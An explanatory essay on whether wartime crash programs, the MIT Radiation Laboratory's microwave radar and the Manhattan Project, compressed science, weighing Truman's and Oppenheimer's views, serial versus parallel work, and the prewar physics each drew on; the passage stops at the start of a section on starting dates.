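# Wartime crash programs and whether a scientific field can be compressed

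## What wartime science is said to show, and the terms of the question

During the Second World War, the United States ran two research programs that turned recent physics into working equipment within a few years. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar from late 1940 onward, and the Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Both were crash programs, meaning large, urgent research efforts that spend money and staff freely to meet a deadline. People have cited them ever since as proof that science can move fast when it must, though one of the men who ran the bomb project doubted that lesson almost at once. Since 2023, some have also held them up as a model for AI safety research, the technical work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Compression here means reaching a scientific or technical result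 in much less calendar time than ordinary research would have taken. The dispute is about compression and where the saved time came from.

### Some physics and two institutions

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with less than one percent of the lighter uranium-235. In fission, a heavy nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two lighter ones, releasing a great deal of energy and a few more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. Reactors also make plutonium, an element heavier than uranium that hardly occurs in nature. It forms when uranium-238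 absorbs a neutron and then decays, and one of its isotopes, plutonium-239, fissions readily.

A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. Microwaves are radio waves with wavelengths of centimeters or tens of centimeters, much shorter than those most radar sets used in the 1930s. At these wavelengths, an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft can produce a narrow beam, which locates a target more exactly.

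The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) provided most of the money for civilian war research. President Franklin Roosevelt created it on 28 June 1941, on top of a committee then one year old, and its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, reported to him alone. OSRD mostly contracted research out to universities and firms. It spent about $536 million between 1941 and 1946, while its staff peaked at some 1,500, and nearly a quarter of its research spending went to the Radiation Laboratory. One of the organizers' first jobs was to find out what facilities and people were available, so Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to 725 colleges and universities to ask. Contracts then tended to go where a recognized expert already worked. The bomb project also began under OSRD but grew too large for it. In 1942 the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District,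 which gave the Manhattan Project its name, to build the plants and laboratories. The Secretary of War ordered General Leslie Groves, who commanded it, to save even a single day wherever he could. Anyone on the project who foresaw even a day's delay was to skip the chain of command and telephone Groves.

### The argument and Oppenheimer's objection

The strongest argument for hurrying rests on dates. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. Roosevelt approved a crash program for a bomb in October 1941, according to Famous Trials' *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, and the first test explosion, code-named Trinity, followed on 16 July 1945, three years and nine months after the decision and less than seven years after the discovery. When Roosevelt decided, nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and plutonium was a newly discovered element.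 Radar is a second case, from a different branch of physics. The Radiation Laboratory started with about thirty people, grew to nearly 4,000, and developed more than 100 radar systems before it closed at the end of 1945. Two successes look more like the result of a method than one does, and both visibly had urgency, money and staff. An advocate concludes that the ordinary pace of science mostly depends on how many people work on a problem and how badly anyone wants the answer, so an urgent field need not wait decades.

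Politicians drew this conclusion within weeks. In the autumn of 1945, President Harry Truman told Congress that recent events were "both proof and prophecy of what science can do". Gleick quotes the line in *Cornell*, a chapter of his biography of the physicist Richard Feynman. By his account, the government's share of American research funding rose from a sixth before the war to five-sixths by its end. During the war, Cornell University's chief experimental physicist had pleaded for a particle accelerator that might cost four or five thousand dollars a year to run. Two months after Hiroshima, the university's physicists asked for a much larger one, at $3 million plus $250,000 a year, and the trustees unanimously approved it without an obvious source of funds.

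J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, read the same events differently. He told a Senate committee that what had happened during the war was not science. TIME's *Terribly More Terrible* quotes him as calling the spirit of the work one of "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". The testimony dates from mid-October 1945, since a Washington dispatch of the 17th, in the Evening Star's *Atomic Bomb Problems* (1945), includes the same answer that TIME reports, that a single raid could kill 40 million Americans. He was probably testifying at the Senate subcommittee hearings of 8 to 26 October on bills for postwar science, which a library catalogue lists as *Scientific research. Hearings on science legislation* (1945). A more vivid version of the objection, often attributed to Oppenheimer, says that earlier decades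 had grown a tree full of ripe fruit and the war merely shook it. That image fits his testimony but does not appear in TIME's report of it.

If Oppenheimer was right, much of the apparent speed depends on the starting date chosen. The bomb took under four years from Roosevelt's decision, but more than three decades from the discovery of the atomic nucleus in 1911. The war years would then be a case of mobilization, which means moving existing knowledge and experts onto a new goal rather than creating a new field. Julian Schwinger, for example, was already a leading nuclear theorist when he moved to the Radiation Laboratory in 1943, so the laboratory had to recruit him but not train him. The biographical article *Julian Schwinger* describes how he soon became its theoretical leader. He devised new mathematical methods for complicated microwave circuits and gave the results in quantities that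 engineers already used.

The testimony calls for some caution, however, because it had a purpose. Oppenheimer was telling senators that the government's wartime control over research should not become the pattern for peacetime, and that physicists depend on talking freely with one another. He therefore had reason to draw a sharp line between war work and real science. Other scientists of the day complained that the war had used up the results of earlier fundamental research, which was also a convenient belief for anyone who wanted the public to fund more. The objection also has at least one exception that Oppenheimer knew well. Gleick describes him as aware, that November, of how little mystery the problems of fission had held, but adds in brackets that implosion, the method of assembling a plutonium bomb by inward compression, was not one of the unremarkable problems.

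### What compression can mean

People disagree partly because they use "compressed" in different senses. Someone who claims that the war compressed science may mean that people quickly built a device, solved new scientific problems, or founded a lasting field. Each claim needs different evidence.

A device succeeds if it works by the deadline, and its builders can manage that without understanding everything about it. *Critical assembly* (Hoddeson, Henriksen and colleagues, 1993), a technical history of Los Alamos, describes the laboratory's research as strongly mission-driven. Under the pressure of deadlines, the scientists added engineering techniques to their usual methods and used a good deal of trial and error, which was faster than waiting for a proper theory. For a bomb in 1945, estimates of certain basic quantities were also good enough. *Manhattan Project Nuclear Science & Technology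 Developments at Los Alamos* (Chadwick, 2021) notes that the staff had too little time and material to measure these quantities directly, so they calculated them from related experiments.

New scientific problems are a harder test because the answer itself has to be new and right. Chadwick offers the best evidence against Oppenheimer on this point. Physicists at Los Alamos needed accurate neutron cross sections, which measure how likely a neutron is to react with a given nucleus. They took apart four university accelerators, reassembled them in New Mexico, and worked out how to make measurements on extremely small samples. Within two years they had values surprisingly close to the best modern ones. Chadwick works at Los Alamos and was introducing an anniversary collection, so a reader may discount his praise, but anyone can check the old values against modern ones. This was real research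 done quickly, but conditions were favorable, since the universities had already built the accelerators and the physicists knew which numbers they wanted before they began.

A lasting field, by contrast, consists of theory, methods, textbooks, training and institutions that continue after the deadline. The wartime programs did lead to such fields, but not by the deadline. The Radiation Laboratory's staff wrote up their work in 28 volumes, which became a foundation of postwar electronics but appeared between 1947 and 1951, after the laboratory had closed. At Los Alamos, theorists ran shock-wave calculations on punched-card machines during the war. Chadwick traces computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flows by computer, to that work, but dates its formulation to the late 1940s. He also credits the Manhattan Project with creating what became the American national laboratories. A crash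 program can therefore plausibly speed up the birth of a field, but a textbook published several years later is of little use to people who need the field's results to meet the deadline.

### Serial and parallel work

Money and staff act very differently on different kinds of work. Parallel work consists of steps that different teams can do at the same time. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so that extra staff cannot shorten the sequence: nobody can test a machine before someone has built it. From this follows a simple bound. A program cannot finish sooner than its longest chain of dependent steps. If that chain takes L months, the whole job contains W team-months of work, and n teams are available, then the finishing time T obeys

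T ≥ max(L, W/n).

A hypothetical program needs 120 team-months of work. Thirty of them form a chain of steps that must be done in order: 6 months to measure a material, 8 to design a plant around the measurements, 10 to build it and 6 to test it. Any team can do the other 90 team-months of work at any time. One team working alone would need 120 months, or ten years. Four teams would need 30 months, with one working through the chain while the other three do the rest. Eight teams would still need 30 months, not 15, because the extra four could not shorten the chain.

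Spending can still help if it goes to the chain. Better equipment might cut the building step from 10 months to 6, which brings the total down to 26. The manager could also start building on a guess on the first day, while measurement and design continue. If the guess is right, the plant is ready before the design work ends in month 14, testing takes 6 more months, and the program finishes in 20 months, provided there are six teams to finish the other work in time. If the guess is wrong, the manager scraps the plant in month 14 and builds again, and the program finishes in month 30, as it would have without the guess, so the only loss is the first plant. A government at war can often take that risk, but peacetime research managers rarely can.

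The example is optimistic in two ways. It ignores the time people lose coordinating with one another, and it assumes that somebody could list the steps before starting. Listing them requires mature science, meaning theory, measurement methods and trained people good enough to identify which sub-problems must be solved to reach a goal. Without it, nobody knows what the pieces of the work are, so a manager cannot assign them and nobody can calculate L. Suppose the 6-month test shows that the original sample did not behave like the material from the plant. The chain then gains a step, and if the cause is something nobody has seen before, no one can tell how long that step will take or how many others depend on it.

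### What to ask of each case

One question about each program, then, is what its people knew at the start. Besides facts and theories, this includes whether they had instruments that could measure what mattered, whether trained people already existed, whether anyone could have listed the main sub-problems, and whether they knew that the goal was possible. In a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, which Los Alamos National Laboratory publishes, Oppenheimer recalled that some colleagues had justified continuing the work partly on the ground that atomic weapons were already known to be possible in principle. Such knowledge removes the risk that the goal is impossible in principle, though a team can still fail on cost or time.

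The scientists also had to make discoveries along the way. A program can schedule work on gaps it knows about, such as a cross section that physicists have yet to measure, but it can't schedule a finding that makes the plan unworkable. Such surprises are the better test of whether urgency speeds up science itself, because nobody had done the underlying research beforehand.

The remaining question is what the money bought. It may have paid for more teams working in parallel, faster equipment for the longest chain of dependent steps, or several risky routes at once when one would have been enough in peacetime. It may also have bought very little. Even OSRD faced a shortage that more money could not quickly fix. By 1944 it had no unoccupied scientists left, and its contractors could take up a new problem only by dropping an old one.

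Nobody can observe how long radar and the atomic bomb would have taken without the war, so every estimate of how much the war sped them up depends on a hypothetical comparison. The nearest substitute is to look at efforts from the same period that stayed slow, some of which also had ample money and urgency. Any criteria for when a crash program can work must account for these slow efforts too, because radar and the bomb had many features in common and cannot by themselves show which ones mattered.

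## Microwave radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940 to 1945

### Radar before the laboratory

Radar worked before the Radiation Laboratory opened. The foreword to the *Index*, the last volume of the laboratory's technical series, traces the idea to 1922, when A. Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young of the US Navy noticed that a steamer on the Potomac interfered with their radio signals. In 1925, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve timed short radio pulses to measure the height of reflecting layers in the upper atmosphere. Their articles influenced radio scientists abroad, especially in Britain, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*. The Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) reports that Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all researching radar by the early 1930s. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* credits Robert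 Watson-Watt with suggesting to a British government committee in 1935 that radio waves could detect enemy aircraft. By 1939 Britain had Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that could detect aircraft more than 100 miles away.

These early sets used long waves. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) lists Chain Home at 6 to 15 meters, the US Army's SCR-270 at 3 meters and the Navy's CXAM at 1.5 meters. The width of a radar beam, in degrees, is roughly

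70 × λ / D,

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the antenna. At 10 centimeters, a dish 1.8 meters wide gives a beam of about 4 degrees. At 1.5 meters, the same beam needs an antenna about 27 meters wide, which is no use in an aircraft.

Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States understood this advantage, but none of them could generate enough power at such short wavelengths. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads on its way to the target and the reflection spreads on its way back. Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the power. The best American source at 10 centimeters, the klystron tube, produced about one watt. The US Army's Signal Corps had tried microwaves anyway, because anti-aircraft guns need a narrow beam. Using the tubes of the mid-1930s, it could detect a ship at 3,000 feet and a vehicle at 250 feet. By 1936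 it had given up and reluctantly adopted the Navy's pulse method at longer wavelengths.

### The cavity magnetron and the Tizard Mission

The magnetron, a vacuum tube in which a magnet bends the paths of electrons, dates from 1916. Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, describes the original as "a device of little promise". In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, redesigned it as the cavity magnetron. They cut a ring of cavities into a copper block around the electrode that emits the electrons. Electrons sweeping past the openings make the cavities resonate, much as air blown across the neck of a bottle makes it sound, and the size of the cavities sets the wavelength. The copper block also held the vacuum, so Randall and Boot could omit the usual glass envelope and cool the metal more efficiently (University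 of Edinburgh, 2024). Their first prototype, sealed with wax, delivered 400 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimeters on 21 February.

Later versions of the magnetron produced kilowatts in short pulses. This suited radar because, as the official American report *Radar* explains, a radar transmitter works for only a tiny part of the time, in bursts that may last a millionth of a second. By August 1940 British researchers had used a magnetron to track aircraft in flight. Two people in a university department had solved the central problem eight months before the American laboratory existed. They worked with wartime urgency, but with far less money and staff than a crash program.

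Britain could not mass-produce the tube, according to the American Physical Society's page *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. In September 1940, a mission under Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Ministry of Aircraft Production, arrived in Washington with one of the Birmingham magnetrons and permission to trade British secrets for American ones. The US Army and Navy expected to learn little about radar from the exchange. Alfred Loomis, a lawyer who ran a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, north of New York City, led a civilian committee that was better prepared. Its members had searched for American microwave equipment that summer and found that no source in the right range was powerful enough, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

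Edward Bowen, the Tizard mission's radar expert, showed the Americans a cavity magnetron. Accounts date the first showing between 19 and 29 September, and Carlson dates the first real test on American soil to 6 October, at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The tube produced about 15 kilowatts at 10 centimeters. Raising the power from one watt to 15 kilowatts in an otherwise unchanged pulsed set would multiply its range by about eleven.

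### From a test to a laboratory

MIT's president, Karl Compton, agreed on 17 October to host a new laboratory, and the government's research committee approved the first contract, for $455,000, on 25 October. The recruits held their first group meeting on 11 November and divided the work among seven groups: pulse generators, transmitter tubes, antennas, receivers, display tubes, klystrons and theory. An eighth group was to fit the parts together. Isidor Rabi, the Columbia physicist who led the research, recalled that people picked their groups much as children pick baseball teams.

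That list is good evidence that the science was mature. Five weeks after the Bell test, physicists, most of whom had never built a radar set, could list the sub-problems of building one because sets at longer wavelengths had the same parts. The groups could also start at the same time because none of them needed another group's discovery first, although almost every part needed a new design for the shorter wavelength.

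The first rooftop system picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941, less than three months after the Bell test. It used separate antennas for sending and receiving, which was impossible in an aircraft. With a single antenna, the outgoing pulse would destroy the receiver's crystal detector unless a switch shut the receiver off during the pulse and turned it back on within microseconds. A team under James Lawson had a workable switch by 10 January, and the equipment first flew on 10 March.

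Physicists from nuclear laboratories took up radar work quickly partly because many of them had built particle accelerators. A cyclotron, the most common large accelerator of the 1930s, uses a powerful high-frequency voltage to drive particles around a vacuum chamber between the poles of a magnet. Its builders therefore knew oscillators, vacuum work and high-voltage equipment before they saw a magnetron, which also depends on charged particles in a magnetic field. Physicists had also studied electromagnetic theory, and microwave parts require more of it than ordinary radio circuits do. Recruiting was easy because these people already knew one another. Some 600 scientists came to a conference on applied nuclear physics in Boston that October, and the organizers signed up the core staff before it ended. They chose the name "Radiation Laboratory" to suggest nuclear physics, which, as MIT Lincoln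 Laboratory notes, outsiders thought too immature to affect the war.

Guerlac, the laboratory's own historian, wrote in its official history, *Radar in World War II*, that the laboratory was "a physicist's world, run for, and as completely as possible by, physicists". The Princeton physicist Henry Smyth concluded from such laboratories in 1944 and 1945 that people trained in fundamental science could solve problems that mere specialists could not. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, found this argument in Smyth's proposals for a large new research laboratory, so it also served as a case for funding physicists. The antenna switch suggests that practical radio skill mattered as well. Lawson was one of the few early staff members with a strong background in amateur radio. Luis Alvarez, a colleague from Berkeley, later said that if pay had matched contributions to the first microwave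 radar, Lawson would have earned more than half of the payroll.

### Staff, money and factories

The laboratory had more than 1,000 employees at the end of 1942 and 3,897 in August 1945, of whom 1,189 were scientists and engineers. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a peak of 3,500.) Some of the best-known physicists left for Los Alamos during that time. MIT's contracts with OSRD totaled $106.8 million, of which 94 percent, or about $100 million, paid for the Radiation Laboratory. MIT News credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar deployed in the war. Industry built an estimated $1.35 billion to $1.5 billion of equipment to its designs, so research and development cost about seven percent as much as production.

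The staff were free to work on many applications at once. Night-fighter radar was the top priority in 1940, but on a test flight in March 1941 the set detected surfaced submarines three miles away, a use that nobody had given high priority. By that autumn the laboratory had at least five anti-submarine projects, each for a different type of aircraft, and early in 1942 anti-submarine radar became its first priority. Meanwhile, a separate group was developing Loran, a navigation system that ships and aircraft could use more than a thousand miles from its stations.

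Production was harder to speed up. Sets built to a prototype's exact dimensions could still perform differently, so engineers often had to redesign them. Every new manufacturer, including a maker of automobile locks that later supplied waveguide parts, also had to learn microwave techniques. The magnetrons needed a new production process, which the Cambridge Historical Society's *Radar* credits to Percy Spencer at Raytheon, a nearby company that made 80 percent of the wartime supply.

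The laboratory avoided some of this delay by building sets by hand. In the summer of 1943, General Electric received an order for 100 units of a large early-warning radar but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. Radiation Laboratory staff built five themselves, the only ones to see wartime service, and the first reached the south coast of England in January 1944. Building by hand was expensive but saved about a year. It worked because a few sets were worth having, but it could not have produced enough to equip an army.

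### The SCR-584, from concept to combat

The SCR-584 was a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and the dates of its development show how much of the time went into research.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 1940 | Loomis's committee and the British make a microwave gun-laying radar one of three founding projects |
| 31 May 1941 | A rooftop prototype automatically tracks an aircraft |
| February 1942 | A truck-mounted version begins formal Army trials at Fort Monroe, Virginia |
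| 2 April 1942 | The Signal Corps orders 1,256 sets |
| May 1943 | Manufacturers deliver the first operational unit |
| February 1944 | Troops first use it in combat, at Anzio in Italy |

The central idea was conical scanning. The antenna points its beam slightly off its axis and rotates the beam around that axis many times a second. The echo from a target on the axis stays equally strong throughout each turn, while the echo from a target to one side grows stronger as the beam swings toward it and weaker as the beam swings away. The timing of the strongest echo gives the direction of the error, and motors turn the antenna until the variation disappears. This allowed a beam 4 degrees wide to follow an aircraft to within about 0.06 degrees without a human operator. In the Fort Monroe trials, the radar sent its data to an electronic computer from Bell Laboratories that predicted where the aircraft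 would be, and the guns brought down towed targets with as few as eight rounds.

The order came about 18 months after the project started, and first combat use came another 22 months later. Administrative delays kept any set from reaching the front in the first nine months after deliveries began. On these figures, halving the research time would have brought first combat use forward by only nine months.

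The radar performed well once it arrived. According to APS, the Germans had by then learned to jam its predecessor, the SCR-268, and the new set caught them unprepared. In the summer of 1944, it also directed guns against V-1 flying bombs over southern England. In the first week after the guns moved to the coast, gunners destroyed 17 percent of the bombs that entered their zone, and in the last week of August they destroyed 74 percent. Shells with proximity fuzes, which explode near a target, arrived in numbers at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to radar alone.

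### What the physicists had to find out

Some of the work was new science, or at least new engineering theory, including the statistics of detecting echoes in noise. Every receiver produces random electrical noise, which physicists had measured and explained in the 1920s, and a distant echo may be no stronger than that noise. A radar designer needs to know how faint an echo an operator can reliably detect and how often the operator will mistake noise for an aircraft. The random error in an average of n independent readings is proportional to 1/√n, so a radar set that combines many echoes can detect a target that no single echo would reveal. The SCR-584 sent 1,707 pulses a second, or about 170 in a tenth of a second, and averaging that many echoes reduces the random fluctuations by a factor of about thirteen. Lawson and the theorist George Uhlenbeck wrote up the subject in *Threshold Signals*,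 a 1950 volume in the laboratory's series.

Microwave circuits needed their own theory. In an ordinary radio circuit, the wavelength is so much longer than the parts that an engineer can treat the current as the same all along a wire. At 10 centimeters, the parts are about as long as the wave, and the signal often travels through a waveguide, a hollow metal pipe, so the designer must calculate the electromagnetic field inside. Doing this from scratch for every bend and junction would have taken far too long. Schwinger's methods let engineers instead combine his results for standard shapes as they would combine ordinary circuit parts. Better crystal detectors required research on silicon and germanium, some of it at the University of Pennsylvania and Purdue University. This research later contributed to the invention of the transistor.

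In the autumn of 1944, Rabi judged that five years of radar research had brought about twenty years of normal progress in crystal theory, antenna design, radio propagation and microwave circuits, a compression by a factor of four. He was not neutral, because he was arguing that the laboratory should write up its results, and nobody can check what twenty normal years would have brought. But he knew the prewar field, and his estimate covers theory and technique as well as devices. It also fits a middle position between Truman's view and Oppenheimer's: the physicists learned a good deal that was new, in areas where they already knew which questions to ask.

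To get narrower beams, the laboratory shortened its radar wavelength from 10 centimeters to 3, and then to about 1.25, in the K band. A memoir published by the National Academies describes its author's work on K-band components in the summer of 1942. The laboratory learned too late that water vapor absorbs microwaves strongly in this region, with a peak near 1.35 centimeters. K-band sets lost much of their range in humid air. Menon (1964), in *Atmospheric Absorption in the Range of Wavelength Between 10 cms and 1 Micron*, dates the basic theoretical work on this absorption, by the physicist J. H. Van Vleck, to the end of the war.

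Humid air absorbs more of a radar signal the farther the signal travels. Suppose the air removes 5 percent of the power in every kilometer. The signal from a target 5 kilometers away travels 10 kilometers out and back and keeps 0.95¹⁰ of its power, or about 60 percent. The signal from a target 50 kilometers away keeps 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and this loss adds to the ordinary weakening with distance. A short test across a river might therefore reveal little of the problem.

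Extra staff would not have removed this difficulty. To measure how strongly air absorbs waves of 1.25 centimeters, a physicist needs a source and a receiver for that wavelength, so some K-band equipment had to exist before anyone could learn that the K band was a poor choice. With less time pressure, the laboratory might have measured the absorption before building radar sets. It lost only one band to the mistake, and microwave radar as a whole was never at risk, because sets at 10 and 3 centimeters already worked.

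During K-band tests, the staff were observing signals from buildings across the Charles River, and the signals disappeared for a while at nearly the same time each day. A technician eventually noticed that a garbage boat smelling of ammonia was passing at those times. The story comes from a 1952 article in Physics Today. According to the article, two physicists, Cleeton and Williams, had already observed in the 1930s that ammonia absorbs microwaves.

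### Whether the war founded new fields

The laboratory deliberately set out to preserve what it had learned. Rabi feared that once the staff scattered, only Bell Laboratories would still have that knowledge. Work on the Radiation Laboratory Series began in late 1944, over the objections of colleagues who thought it wrong to write books while the fighting went on. About 250 people stayed after Japan's surrender to finish the series, and by the end of 1945 they had most of the manuscripts ready. The 28 volumes ran to more than 16,000 pages. In his foreword to one of them, *Propagation of Short Waves* by Bent, Craig and colleagues (1951), the laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, wrote that the wartime effort had resulted in "a great body of information and new techniques". Hackaday's writer, an engineer who first came across the volumes in the 1980s, was surprised to find several of them useful.

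Universities then turned this material into a discipline. The laboratory's Basic Research Division stayed open at MIT after the rest had closed, and on 1 July 1946 it joined the new Research Laboratory of Electronics, which worked on both physics and engineering. In November 1942, William Hansen had begun planning a microwave laboratory at Stanford. A year later he predicted that every major university would have to offer strong teaching in the physics and radio engineering that radar had brought forward. The war had also produced potential students for these subjects. By Galison's account, 5,000 students at Harvard alone took a wartime electronics course that prepared them for radar, and the university expected many to come back.

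Several fields of pure research grew quickly from the same equipment. Researchers use microwave spectroscopy to identify molecules and study their structure from the frequencies they absorb. They examined ammonia first and most thoroughly, according to Physics Today, partly because its absorption falls in the K band, a radar band for which discarded parts were plentiful. The failed radar sets thus supplied cheap instruments for a new science. In nuclear magnetic resonance, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field absorb radio waves at characteristic frequencies. Edward Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound, all from the Radiation Laboratory, detected it in solid matter in December 1945, while Felix Bloch's group at Stanford found it independently in liquids. Radio astronomers, who study radio waves from space, gained sensitive receivers.

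But all three fields had begun before the war, with the early work on ammonia, Rabi's use of magnetic resonance on molecular beams at Columbia in the late 1930s, and the detection of radio waves from the Milky Way by Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories earlier in that decade. Radar gave these fields far better instruments and many more people who could use the instruments. Popular accounts sometimes credit radar with much more. The Christian Science Monitor's *At War on the Battlefield and in the Lab*, a review of a history of radar, names radio astronomy, the transistor and the microwave oven among radar's products.

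Guerlac's history covers research, production and military use between 1940 and 1945. It remains the fullest account of what the laboratory did, although it could not cover the consequences. Skolnik explains in *Detecting Radar's Development* that Guerlac's history stayed unpublished for 40 years because some inventors feared for their patent rights. Paul Forman, a historian of physics, asks whether physicists who used radar equipment after the war continued their own lines of research or let the equipment determine what they studied. To judge continuity, he first surveys the prewar experiments that needed the highest radio frequencies then available. Galison argues that the war transformed physicists' instruments and led many physicists to accept large, centrally managed laboratories as the normal way to do research. He leaves open whether the lessons they drew from the war were the real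 reasons for their success.

The work on radar also held back other research in physics. Sixty-nine academic institutions had people on the laboratory's staff by 1945, and Rabi acknowledged that basic science had stalled while they were away. John Wheeler of Princeton, among others, complained that the war had drained the country's "scientific capital", writing in a December 1945 draft request for a government-funded laboratory.

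## What was known about fission before the bomb project began

Radar sets were already in use along the British coast when the Radiation Laboratory opened. The bomb project had no earlier device to improve, and it relied on much newer physics. When Roosevelt approved the program in October 1941, physicists had known about the neutron for less than ten years and about fission for less than three. But they had already answered, on small budgets, most of the questions that determined whether a bomb was possible.

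### From the neutron to fission

James Chadwick of Cambridge University identified the neutron in February 1932. Until then, physicists had bombarded nuclei with protons and other positively charged particles, which nuclei, also positively charged, repel. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter even a heavy nucleus at low speed. This removed one obstacle, but few people concluded that useful energy would follow. APS's *James Chadwick* credits the discovery with making the bomb "a very real prospect", but that is a judgment from hindsight. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what scientists said at the time. Ernest Rutherford, who headed the Cambridge laboratory, dismissed hopes of using atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. In January 1936 the Danish theorist Niels Bohr told an audience in Copenhagen that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists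 learned about nuclear reactions.

In 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, worked out that a reaction in which a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released more than one would prove Rutherford wrong. If k is the average number of those neutrons that cause another reaction, each generation of reactions is k times as large as the one before, so the chain grows if k is greater than 1 and dies out if k is less than 1. Szilard filed a British patent on the idea in 1934, according to Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026). He knew of no element that behaved this way, but he had identified what physicists needed to measure. Badash and colleagues conclude that only Szilard seriously considered a chain reaction before 1938, though their examples suggest that others came close. In 1934, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau remarked that "one is all set" if somebody finds a neutron reaction that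 releases further neutrons.

That same year in Rome, Enrico Fermi began firing neutrons at one element after another. As Gosling (2010) points out in *The Manhattan Project*, Fermi produced fission when he reached uranium but did not recognize it. Many physicists thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years trying to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that one of them was barium, which is only a little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch realized over Christmas that the nucleus had split. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. Frisch detected the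 fragments on 13 January 1939.

The discovery of fission removed the largest uncertainty, because it showed that a single slow neutron could release a great deal of energy from a heavy nucleus. By the spring of 1939, several groups had found that fission also released neutrons, so physicists could now test Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in uranium.

### From fission to a feasible weapon

Bohr and John Wheeler of Princeton published a theory of fission within a few months of its discovery, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). They worked quickly because physicists already modeled the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which a neutron could stretch until it broke in two. Bohr also argued that slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235, whereas Fermi had guessed uranium-238. By March 1940, John Dunning's group at Columbia University and Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota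 had shown that Bohr was right. Gosling explains that this left two problems. Uranium-235, which makes up one uranium atom in 140, had to be separated from other uranium atoms with the same chemistry. A bomb also needs a chain reaction with fast neutrons, which nobody could test without samples rich in uranium-235.

Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, worked on the second problem on paper that same month. They were at the University of Birmingham, where Randall and Boot had first run their magnetron a few weeks earlier, but as enemy aliens they could not join the secret radar work. Earlier estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb had run to tons. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough, so an aircraft could carry the weapon. Their figure was too optimistic, since it depended on a cross section that nobody had measured.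 But it turned a vague possibility into the industrial question of whether anyone could separate kilograms of the isotope. They also warned that Germany might have had the same idea, because "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* includes this warning among their main points. The warning is also good evidence of how far open, peacetime research had already gone.

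Plutonium offered a way around isotope separation because it is a different element from uranium and can be separated from it by ordinary chemistry. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California discovered it in December 1940 and soon showed that it fissioned. By then physicists had begun to keep such results secret. The group submitted its findings to a journal, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Inference. The discovery meant that the project no longer depended on a single material, but making plutonium in quantity required a reactor, and nobody had built one.

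The British government had meanwhile set up the MAUD Committee to follow up the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. The committee divided the research among four universities and reported in July 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, it concluded that a bomb was feasible, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. The committee's report also named a preferred method of separating isotopes. It mainly removed doubt among the people who would have to pay for the work, because officials in Washington trusted the physicists who wrote it.

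The committee could list the main sub-problems but could not reliably estimate how long they would take to solve. The bomb took four years from that July, twice the committee's estimate. The committee also dismissed plutonium, which was later used in the Trinity test and in one of the two bombs dropped on Japan. When large-scale funding arrived a few months after that estimate, scientists knew enough to plan the work, but not enough to plan it accurately.

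### The Chicago reactor and the Los Alamos lectures

Until late 1942, nobody had shown that a real assembly of uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The uranium-238 in natural uranium absorbs many neutrons without splitting, impurities absorb others, and some escape. Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942 at the University of Chicago, in the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab), the Manhattan Project's center for reactor and plutonium research. The reactor consisted of about 42 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide in 330 tonnes of graphite, which slows neutrons down. Nagamiya counts roughly three years of reactor research before it, including several assemblies at Columbia that were too small to sustain a reaction. The experiment also showed that reactors could in principle supply plutonium. Roosevelt had made his decision almost fourteen months earlier, so the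 government committed itself before it had this proof.

In April 1943, Robert Serber, a theorist who had worked with Oppenheimer at Berkeley, gave the first staff at Los Alamos a short course of lectures on the state of the theory. The lectures gave newcomers from many universities the same account of what they knew and what they still had to measure, though they resolved no uncertainty about the physics itself. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes the basic theory as understood in outline by then. The missing quantities included the exact average number of neutrons released in each fission and many of the cross sections. Because the staff knew what was missing, they could start about a dozen lines of research within the first months, much as the Radiation Laboratory had divided its work among seven groups. Their hope that a single bomb design would suit both uranium and plutonium failed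 in 1944.

### How the starting date changes the answer

The first test explosion followed these events after very different intervals.

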